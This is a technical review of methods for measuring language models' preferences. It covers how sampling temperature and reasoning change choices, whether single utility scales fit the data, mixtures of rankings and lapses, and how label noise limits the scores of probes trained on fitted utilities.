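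*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) studied nine open-weight models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The most probable outcomes stabilised quickly under repeated sampling, and the overall patterns held under greedy decoding and at other temperatures. This suggests that repeated sampling identifies a model's favourites reliably, but fitted utilities must also be accurate for the middle of the ranking.

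Temperature can matter more when a study reports the size of an effect. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* measures how strongly details linked to group membership influence a model's choices. Its main method takes one answer per prompt, usually at a temperature of zero. As a check, the researchers sampled DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 20 times per prompt at a temperature of 1. In one condition, the estimated effect fell from 22.2 percentage points, which was close to the study's reference value, to 16.3, which was below it. In another condition, the conclusion stayed the same. The researchers changed the temperature and the number of answers together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

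Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can exaggerate or hide a detail's effect on the model's choices. If a detail moves the logit gap from −0.2 to 0.2, the choice rate rises from 45% to 55% at temperature 1, but from 0% to 100% at temperature 0. If the detail moves the gap from 1 to 3, the rate rises from 73% to 95% at temperature 1, but stays at 100% at temperature 0.

### When the model reasons first

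All of this assumes that the model answers immediately. That holds for the template in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which requires the reply to begin with "Task A:" or "Task B:". But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and then temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the final letter. If $r$ stands for a possible piece of reasoning and $d_r$ for the logit gap after it, the probability of answering A is

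$$P_T(A) = \sum_r P_T(r)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_r/T}}$$

Once a model has written its reasoning, its answer is often nearly certain, so most of the randomness in repeated answers comes from differences in the reasoning.

Temperature can reverse a preference when a model reasons before answering. Suppose a model choosing between two flats starts by considering cost 40% of the time, light 30% and location 30%. If it starts with cost, it always picks flat B, and otherwise it always picks flat A. At a temperature of 1, it picks A 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the most common starting point even more common, so A's share falls to 53% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.25. With greedy decoding, the model always starts with cost and picks B, a reversal that rescaling the utilities could not produce.

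Repeated answers are also more useful here than the probability of the final letter, because each answer samples a new line of reasoning, while the probability reflects only the reasoning that came before it. In the example, that probability would be close to 0% or 100% every time, and only repeated sampling would reveal the 60–40 split. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured a related kind of variation by sampling ten long answers per question at a temperature of 0.9 and inferring the model's value preferences from each. The answers agreed more in models with alignment training, and more on everyday moral dilemmas than on questions about politics, crime or technology.

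A model told to answer with one letter may still reason first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but they still answered at length a third of the time. The study measured accuracy, and questions about preferences may prompt less working. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues also note that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so the one-letter analysis mainly applies to older and open-weight models.

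Reasoning seems to leave most choices unchanged. In *GYROval*, models made the same choice with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of items. Buchanan and Foster found that asking four models to explain themselves generally made their choices between portfolios more deterministic, much as a lower temperature would. But it also raised the estimated risk aversion of some models and lowered that of others, and it usually increased the position bias. Making all choices more deterministic would enlarge any position bonus measured in log-odds, but it couldn't explain why Qwen 3 8B's bonus changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

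There is a similar sign in the exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika said that adding reasoning brought these rates much closer to 1. An exchange rate depends on a ratio of utility differences, so multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change it. If the rates moved, the reasoning must have changed the utilities relative to each other.

Differences between answers given with and without reasoning can also come from changes in the prompt's wording. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the one-letter question from Mazeika and colleagues for models with reasoning switched off. For models with reasoning switched on, it adds an instruction to take time to reason and changes the answer format.

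Reasoning also creates a timing problem for probes, because Gilg and colleagues record Gemma's activations before the model writes anything. Their patching experiment suggests that when the model has to name its choice first, these activations already largely determine the choice. If they instead fitted utilities to choices made after reasoning, the same activations could at best predict an average over the reasoning the model might write. A lower probe score on those utilities would not necessarily mean weaker or less consistent preferences, because the model might form part of its preference only after the activations are recorded.

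## Whether one utility scale with independent noise fits the choices

Fitting software returns a utility for every item, even when the model's choices look nothing like a noisy ranking. A Thurstonian fit assumes that an item's average utility stays the same whichever item it is compared with, and that the random noise in the two items' utilities is independent. The second assumption rules out, for example, a temporary preference for poetry that raises the utility of every poem at once.

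If the noise is also the same size for every item, the utility gaps between successive items must sum to the gap between the first and last. Suppose a model picks a limerick over a recipe 90% of the time, and the recipe over a geometry proof 90% of the time. With the noise term set to 1, each rate implies a gap of 1.28, so the gap between the limerick and the proof is 2.56, and the model should pick the limerick over the proof 99.5% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no single scale with equal noise can reproduce all three rates, however many answers the researchers collect.

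### The evidence for a single ranking

The evidence for a common ranking is strong, at least in large models. Mazeika and colleagues drew random triples of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Answering by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones.

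In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven newer models in four domains. Three domains covered lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth covered policy proposals. Across the 28 fits, the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Average accuracy was highest for religions (0.986) and lowest for policies (0.921).

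Neither held-out accuracy nor the cycle rate measures how strongly a model prefers one item to another. The choices among the limerick, recipe and proof would easily pass both checks, so passing them is weak evidence about the distances between items, and a probe trained by ridge regression has to predict those distances too.

### Do the utilities guide anything else?

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the utilities affect how well a model works. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two texts without seeing the promised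 outcomes.

The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges could tell good work from bad, since text written when the prompt instead urged the model to do its best won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Models also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could make a difference.

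These utilities predicted choices very well but had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, although a fictional sponsor may be a weak incentive. A probe that predicts such utilities is therefore predicting choices, and we would need separate evidence that it also predicts effort.

### A stricter test of the scale

Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than having no cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The limerick example fails this condition because 60% is less than 90%.

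In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of their four tasks asked for value judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The self-driving car task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on such dilemmas. The other two tasks had correct answers and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and under four versions of the prompt.

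The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. For every triple in that ranking, measure how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one falls short of what strong transitivity requires, and average these shortfalls. A triple that meets the condition counts as zero.
3. Fit a curve that turns differences in average win rate into choice probabilities. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
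4. Simulate 1,000 new sets of answers from this curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair, to see how large a shortfall chance alone would produce.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfall was larger than chance could plausibly explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

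Mixing answers from different wordings and orders could cause such failures by itself, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained, and its median size ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With this many answers, even tiny excesses can be statistically significant, so the size matters more than the p-value.

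The letters that labelled the options could still have contributed. They were random, but the published pseudocode draws them once per pair and keeps them for every wording, order and repetition. If the experiment followed the pseudocode and a model favours certain letters, one item in each pair gets an advantage that repeating the question or changing the order doesn't remove. If the letters decided every choice, three equally funny jokes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated with fixed letters, but they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for each answer would remove the problem.

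### What a failed test rules out

The version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues use can violate strong transitivity, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues argue that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity, and conclude that no single utility scale can explain the choices, however noisy it is. Their premise is true of the models they define, in which every item's noise has the same distribution.

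For example, suppose items A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.

| Pair | Gap in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.14 | 99.98% |
| B over C | 0.5 | 3.00 | 56.6% |
| A over C | 1.0 | 3.00 | 63.1% |

Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 99.98% of the time, but A wins only 63.1% of the time, even though each item has one mean utility and the noise is independent. C's utility varies so much that A's larger lead in mean utility barely raises its chance of winning.

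He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, identify the weaker condition that such models do have to meet. Moderate transitivity requires A to beat C more often than the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three rates are equal. They prove that choice probabilities meet this condition exactly when they can be written as

$$P(x \succ y) = F\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right)$$

Here $F$ is an increasing curve that is symmetric around 50%, and $d$ measures how different two items are. The distance $d$ from A to C must be no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. In a Thurstonian model, $d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, which has this property. The utility gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, while the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio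 of gap to distance for A and C therefore can't be below the smaller of the other two ratios.

If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the three standard conditions make these demands:

| Condition | How often A has to beat C | Models that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | At least 80% | Bradley-Terry, and Thurstonian models with equal, independent noise |
| Moderate transitivity | More than 60% | Thurstonian models with unequal variances or correlated noise |
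| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | Any model in which the higher-ranked item always wins at least half the time |

People often violate strong transitivity too. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which participants picked the larger of two rectangles. Participants correctly chose a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a very different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, and participants chose each half the time when comparing the two. A single scale of perceived area can explain these results if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

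The GPT-OSS example would break even weak transitivity if its rates held in the long run, and unequal variances could not explain that. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so a few are likely to form cycles by chance. The average shortfall from strong transitivity doesn't show how many triples break the moderate condition. Comparing that number with the number expected by chance would test the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, and would require no new answers.

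Even with unequal variances, independent noise can't fit some patterns of choice. He and Natenzon retell an old example about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't end the hesitation, yet the child immediately prefers a bicycle with a bell to one without. A Thurstonian model can explain this by giving the pony a lot of noise. But suppose the child also immediately prefers a pony with a ribbon to a plain one. Then both the ponies and the bicycles need low noise, and the model can't explain the hesitation between them. Correlated noise can, because a mood that favours bicycles can raise the utility of both bicycles together. A language model that chooses consistently among poems and among proofs, but inconsistently between poems and proofs, would show the same pattern, and independent noise could not fit it.

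### Which variances the probe studies assume

Mazeika and colleagues let the noise variances differ, while Gilg's earlier write-up keeps them equal. Gilg and colleagues follow Mazeika and colleagues in fitting one utility per task, but their description is compatible with either assumption. They note that a fit does not determine the zero or the unit, which suggests free variances, because equal noise would normally fix the unit. But they also use a $\sigma$ for each task to select the better-measured ones, which suggests $\sigma$ is an error bar.

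Assuming equal noise can change the order of the labels. If researchers fitted an equal-noise model to the three choice rates for A, B and C, with the same number of comparisons for each pair, C would come out 0.26 above B, even though B has the higher mean and beats C 57% of the time. This happens because C beats A 37% of the time, while B almost never does, and the equal-noise fit raises C's utility to account for those wins over a strong rival. Such reversals should be less common with many varied rivals, but an equal-noise fit still tends to pull the utilities of very noisy items towards the middle.

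Estimating a separate noise variance for each item takes more data, because each item has two parameters instead of one. With only 15 comparisons, a task that is chosen over a high-utility task but not over a low-utility one could have a high noise variance, or the result could be chance. An equal-noise fit may therefore be the better choice despite its bias.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. This is plausible for a model that reasons first, like the earlier example of one that picks a different flat depending on whether it starts by considering cost. Their model gives the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ as

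$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\Lambda(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

For each answer, the language model draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using that ranking's scores, $\theta_{ik}$ and $\theta_{jk}$. $\Lambda$ is the logistic curve.

A mixture like this can violate even weak transitivity. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often, each listed from best to worst: limerick, recipe, proof; recipe, proof, limerick; and proof, limerick, recipe. It picks the limerick over the recipe, the recipe over the proof, and the proof over the limerick, each two thirds of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, a single-scale fit would give all three the same utility and predict 50% for every pair.

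To summarise how many rankings a fit uses, Chawla and colleagues report an effective count, which equals $k$ when $k$ rankings have equal weight and is lower when a few dominate. Human answers to the Moral Machine, for example, split into rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective count of about 2.6. They allowed up to five rankings per fit and found these counts (an asterisk marks fits that converged poorly):

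| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

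Some of the rankings are easy to interpret. The main human ranking in the Moral Machine favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking that resembles the main human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

Factual tasks also produce several rankings, so finding several rankings doesn't necessarily mean a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as structured confusion about particular items.

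The mixture also fails to explain some of the violations that motivated it. In eight of the 28 combinations, the effective count is 1.00, meaning the fitted mixture is a single Bradley-Terry ranking. Such a ranking always satisfies strong transitivity, yet at least seven of these eight combinations violate it by more than chance. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the median excess is 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest in the study. Something else must cause these violations, perhaps unequal or correlated noise, or quirks of particular pairs such as their letters.

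The highest counts may also be less reliable. Three of them are above 4.4, close to the limit of five. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. It also did worse when many rankings were similar to each other or when random choices dominated.

The best evidence for the mixture comes from held-out pairs. Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest and compared the predicted choice rates with the real ones. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without random choices. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

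Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on those two tasks to one ranking being nearly enough. But the effective number of rankings is well above 1 for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on city populations. If the extra rankings don't improve predictions, they may not reflect anything real. The mixture was also compared only with Bradley-Terry models, so some of its advantage could come from noise that differs between items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise.

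### What a probe learns from an averaged label

Suppose a model ranks tasks by fun 70% of the time and by usefulness 30% of the time. The fun ranking is limerick, recipe, proof, and the usefulness ranking is the reverse. With no other noise, the model picks the more fun task in any pair 70% of the time. An equal-noise fit gives the three tasks utilities of 0.35, 0 and −0.35, which predict rates of 64% for the neighbouring pairs and 76% for the limerick over the proof. If the model used each ranking half the time, all three utilities would be equal and a probe would have nothing to learn, even though the model is never indifferent between two tasks.

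Usually, fun and usefulness would not be exact opposites. Suppose instead that they are unrelated across tasks, with scores $f$ and $g$ that each have a variance of 1. As long as the choice probabilities are not too extreme, the fitted utility is then roughly proportional to

$$0.7f + 0.3g$$

If the activations encode both scores linearly, a probe can learn this sum and predict the labels almost perfectly. Its predictions would correlate at 0.92 with fun and 0.39 with usefulness. Researchers could therefore use the probe to identify which tasks the model picks most often overall, but they could not tell from how well it predicts the labels that there are two rankings.

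The probe outputs a single number, so it can't recover the two scores separately. A task that is very fun but useless can get the same label as one that is mediocre in both respects. The probe also can't predict which ranking the model will use in the next comparison, because its input is a single task. If a new prompt made the model use the rankings 30% and 70% of the time instead, the old probe's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.72 with the new utilities, even though neither ranking had changed.

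Recovering both rankings would require a separate label for each. Researchers could fit a mixture and train one probe on each ranking's scores. The probes would also help to check the mixture, since Chawla and colleagues say their rankings lack independent validation and suggest looking for them in the activations. Gilg and colleagues can fit each persona separately because the prompt identifies the persona behind every choice, but when a model switches between rankings under a fixed prompt, the ranking behind each choice is unknown.

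The sparse comparisons used to train probes also make it hard to tell whether such switching occurs. Gilg's earlier write-up covers so few of the possible pairs that probably few triples had all three pairs compared, let alone repeatedly. A practical solution would be to choose 50 of the tasks and ask about every pair many times, as Chawla and colleagues did, before fitting a single scale to the full set.

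### Allowing for lapses

A lapse is an answer that doesn't depend on the options, as when a model declines to weigh one life against another and picks at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, include lapses in a model that estimates preferences and decision errors together. For a single choice between two options, it becomes

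$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{\epsilon}{2} + (1-\epsilon)\,\Lambda\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lapse rate and $\beta$ is the precision, which measures how closely choices follow the utilities. This has the same form as a single ranking in the mixture of Chawla and colleagues.

With a lapse rate of 10%, even the best item can't win more than 95% of its comparisons in the long run. A fit that ignores lapses therefore underestimates large utility gaps. Suppose a task wins 14 of 15 comparisons against rivals with a utility of zero. An ordinary Thurstonian fit puts its utility at 1.50, but a fit that allows for 10% lapses puts it at 2.09. Lapses mainly affect the extremes of the scale, where sparse comparisons already make the estimates unreliable.

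A constant lapse rate can't explain failures of strong transitivity, because it moves every choice rate the same proportion of the way towards 50% and so leaves their order unchanged. Lapses could explain the failures if they were more common in some pairs, for instance if a model picked at random only when both options involved human lives. Refusals may cause a similar problem. Gilg and colleagues trained a Qwen model to behave like a sadist, and a probe for its preferences reached a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary assistant. They attribute the drop partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals that made the utilities noisier.

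Abels and colleagues can estimate lapses more easily than a typical probe study because they fit only a handful of parameters to thousands of choices. They assume that utility depends on the model's own payoff, a partner's payoff, the inequality between the two, and an environmental outcome, whereas a typical probe study gives every item its own utility. They caution, however, that different explanations can fit the same choices. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, a low contribution could mean that the model cares little about its partner or that it doesn't plan ahead. It is also impossible to tell from the precision $\beta$ whether a model evaluates options badly or evaluates them well and then chooses erratically.

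Abels and colleagues fitted this model to three language models' answers on 15 sets of standard choice tasks and, separately, to their behaviour in three games about shared resources. With no persona, the choice-task fits for all three language models put about as much weight on a partner's payoff as on the model's own. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. When they used the choice-task fits to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead doesn't matter, the fits consistently underestimated how much the language models would earn for themselves. Allowing for lapses and imprecise choices did not eliminate this error. As in the experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, preferences fitted to one kind of choice predicted other behaviour poorly, although the fits from one game did help to predict the others.

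Researchers who train probes could fit separate models to the same comparisons, assuming equal noise, unequal variances, lapses or, where there are enough answers, several rankings. They could then compare the predicted choice rates on held-out pairs, not just the predicted winners. If the single-scale models also gave nearly the same utilities, choosing among them would make little difference to the probe.

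## How random label error caps a probe's score

A probe could predict exactly the utility that each task would get from unlimited comparisons and still score below 1, because the test labels contain random error. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use a weighted sum of an AI model's activations to predict brain recordings, which vary even when a person sees the same picture twice. They call the highest achievable score the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the ceiling is unknown, a low score could mean either a poor model or noisy data.

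### From reliability to a ceiling

Write a label as $y = s + e$. Here $s$ is the part that would recur in every run, which includes any systematic error, and $e$ is the random error. Let $\hat{u}$ be the probe's prediction. If $e$ is unrelated to the activations, it is also unrelated to anything computed from them, so the covariance of $\hat{u}$ with $y$ equals its covariance with $s$. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

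$$r(\hat{u}, y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{u}, s)}{\mathrm{SD}(\hat{u})\,\mathrm{SD}(y)} = r(\hat{u}, s)\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(s)}{\mathrm{SD}(y)}$$

The reliability $R$ is the variance of $s$ divided by the variance of $y$, so the last factor is its square root:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R}$$

"True" here means only that the random error is gone, since $s$ still contains any systematic error. A perfect probe scores $\sqrt{R}$, which is the ceiling. If $R$ is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9, and a probe with a true correlation of 0.8 scores 0.72. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that the ceiling holds for every possible predictor, linear or not. The best prediction for an item is the average label it would get over many runs, and that average correlates with the labels from one run at exactly $\sqrt{R}$.

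Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The textbook correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$, where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. It suits two noisy tests, such as one of memory and one of vocabulary, when the goal is to estimate how closely the underlying abilities are related. Correcting a probe's score requires only the labels' reliability, because the same prompt gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the predictions therefore contain no comparable random error. Poor probe weights do make the predictions worse, but the score is supposed to reflect that.

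### Noise in the training labels

The formula applies to a probe that has already been trained. Noise in the training labels lowers $r_{\text{true}}$ itself by pulling the probe's weights away from their best values. Adding training tasks reduces this effect because the errors of different tasks partly cancel. Adding test tasks gives a more precise estimate of the probe's correlation with the noisy test labels, but raising the ceiling on that correlation takes more comparisons per test task.

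As an invented example, suppose that 400 activation values determine each task's utility exactly, and that random error makes up 6% of the variance in the labels. Researchers fit a probe to those 400 values by ordinary least squares. If the values are normally distributed, the noise adds an expected error variance to the predictions of

$$\mathrm{Var}(e)\,\frac{400}{N-401}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks. With 4,000 tasks, this is under 1% of the label variance, and the predictions correlate with the error-free utilities at 0.996. With 500 tasks, it is 24%, and the correlation falls to 0.89. The ceiling from noise in the test labels is 0.97 in both cases.

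Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, call this the test-data-noise ceiling because it assumes unlimited training data. They note that a more realistic ceiling would also depend on the size of the training set and the fitting method. A probe can therefore fall short of $\sqrt{R}$ even if the activations contain all the information needed for the prediction.

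An experiment on brain scans shows the effects of both kinds of noise. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, predicted people's cognitive test scores and grip strength from scans, then added artificial noise to these targets. When reliability fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, the share of variance explained halved, from 0.23 to 0.12 for overall cognition. Noisier evaluation targets alone should have cut it by only a third, to about 0.15, so the rest of the loss probably came from training on noisier targets. Better labels can also make up for a smaller sample. When Gell and colleagues predicted age, 652 people with a target reliability of 0.81 gave about the same accuracy as 4,450 people with a target reliability of 0.49.

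### Estimating reliability from repeated runs

Nobody can observe $s$ and $e$ separately, but a second run of the whole measurement is enough to estimate their variances. If the two runs give labels $s + e_1$ and $s + e_2$, with independent errors of equal variance, then the covariance between the runs is just the variance of $s$. Dividing it by the variance of the labels gives

$$r(y_1, y_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = R$$

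The correlation between two runs is therefore the reliability itself, and the ceiling is its square root. Two runs correlate less with each other than a perfect probe would with either one, because both runs contain error. Maier and colleagues cite work by van Bree and colleagues showing that neuroscientists often mistake the correlation between runs for the ceiling. This mistake sets the ceiling too low and makes models look closer to perfect than they are.

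Researchers with only one run can split its answers into two random halves, fit each half separately and correlate the results. Each half has about twice the error variance of the full set, so this correlation is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it by giving the reliability of $k$ times as much data:

$$R_k = \frac{k R}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

For example, a correlation of 0.89 between halves implies a reliability of 0.94 for the full set. This method works less well when each task has few comparisons. A task with a utility 1.5 above each of its rivals has a 35% chance of winning all 15 of its comparisons, but a 62% chance of winning all seven in one half, so the fits to the halves would contain many more extreme utilities. The halves also aren't independent if a program used early answers to choose later pairs. A complete second run avoids both problems.

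The second run has to be independent too. Maier and colleagues find that noise shared between trials inflates every estimator they study, because shared noise is counted as signal. Two runs of forced choices would share noise if the second reused the first run's option orders. For the same reason, the high correlations that Gilg and colleagues found after leaving out whole task collections are not reliabilities. Real changes between runs lower the estimates instead. If a developer updated the model between runs, any new preferences would count as noise.

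Correcting a correlation can also give badly wrong results when the reliability is low or uncertain. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two scores of how difficult images are for an AI model to learn, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near zero, and Spearman's correction produced impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1, in 70 of the 100 classes. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities to keep the correction small. Sampling error is negligible for a correlation of 0.94 over thousands of tasks, but a probe test on 50 tasks from one topic would deserve more caution.

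### The ceiling for Gemma's labels

In Gilg's earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the utilities from three replication runs with new seeds correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. If this is the reliability of the test labels, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.94}$, or 0.97, and the probe's score of 0.86 corrects to

$$\frac{0.86}{\sqrt{0.94}} \approx 0.89$$

The squared correlations show that the probe's predictions account for 74% of the variance in the test labels. Random error between runs accounts for 6%, which is less than a quarter of the variance the probe leaves unexplained. The remaining 20% is consistent across runs, but the probe doesn't predict it. That part might be missing from the activations at this layer and token, or the model might encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

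This calculation assumes that the original run and the replications were equally reliable. If they weren't, the correlation between two runs is $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$, and a third run is needed to separate them:

$$R_1 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

If the replications correlated with each other at 0.96, for instance, the original run would have a reliability of 0.92.

The test labels also came from a separate round of comparisons on 4,000 new tasks, which could have been noisier. But random error would explain the whole shortfall only if their reliability were as low as 0.74. If 15 comparisons per task give a reliability of 0.94, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.74 for fewer than three. Averaging the test labels over four such rounds would raise their reliability to 0.98, but would raise the expected score only from 0.86 to 0.88.

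The later paper, by Gilg and colleagues, gives a similar result. It reports a correlation of 0.867 for Gemma. Correcting for label error raises this to 0.89 with the earlier reliability of 0.94, or to 0.88 with a reliability of 0.975, the correlation between the paper's utilities with and without the sentence "You are a helpful assistant."

Even without replication, the formula gives a lower bound on reliability. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so $R$ must be at least the square of the observed correlation.

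| Model | Probe's correlation with test labels | Lowest possible reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model | 0.915 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, fine-tuned to be a sadist | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Random error can therefore make up at most about 11% of the variance in Qwen's labels, or slightly more after allowing for sampling error in the correlation. This bound holds only if the errors in the test labels are unrelated to the probe's predictions, which is plausible because the test used an independent run with separate tasks. A low score is much weaker evidence about reliability. The sadist's score, for example, could come from a perfect probe and labels with a reliability of 0.5, or from a mediocre probe and labels with a reliability of 0.95.

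### Reliability depends on what the runs varied

Different seeds change the model's answers and can change which pairs the program samples. Gilg's replications all used the same question wording, so any effect of that wording recurred in every run and counted as reliable.

Li and Ni found that repeating the same prompt can overstate reliability. They tested language models on multiple-choice questions with several instruction wordings and option orders. They took the answer with the highest logit, so repeating a prompt gave identical results, and the reliability across repeats would have been perfect. But when they counted differences between prompts as error, the reliability of question difficulty measured with one prompt was at most 0.65 for every model they tested. A single right or wrong answer is a much cruder measure than a fitted utility, so this figure may not apply to probe labels.

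Generalizability theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, divides the variance in scores among its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it with simulated data in which three language models rate 120 written requests from English learners, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. Agreement between repeated runs is 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 once differences between prompts and between models count as error. Averaging five runs of the same prompt and model raises that reliability to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts and two models raises it to 0.88.

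The same approach works for fitted utilities. Researchers could take 500 tasks, four wordings of the choice question and two option orders, one that lists each pair alphabetically and one that reverses it. For every combination of wording and order, they would do three runs with fresh seeds, drawing new pairs and new answers each time. This is a crossed design, because every task appears under every combination. It produces 24 sets of utilities, which the researchers rescale to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The utility of task $i$ under wording $w$, order $o$ and seed $s$ is then

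$$u_{iwos} = m_i + a_{iw} + c_{io} + d_{iwo} + e_{iwos}$$

Here $m_i$ is the task's average over all wordings and orders. The next two terms are the shifts that the wording and the order each cause for this task, and $d_{iwo}$ is a further shift specific to their combination. The last term is random error. With ordinary ratings, a wording can also raise every score, which counts as error if the analyst cares about absolute scores. Utilities have no fixed zero, so only changes relative to other tasks matter.

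Because every set has a variance of 1, the researchers can calculate the size of each part from four average correlations. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What two runs have in common | Average correlation | Parts that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | 0.94 | $m$, $a$, $c$ and $d$ |
| Wording only | 0.89 | $m$ and $a$ |
| Order only | 0.75 | $m$ and $c$ |
| Neither | 0.72 | $m$ |

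Subtracting the last row from the second gives 0.17 for the effect of wording, and subtracting it from the third gives 0.03 for the effect of order. The combination of wording and order accounts for another 0.02, and random error accounts for the remaining 0.06.

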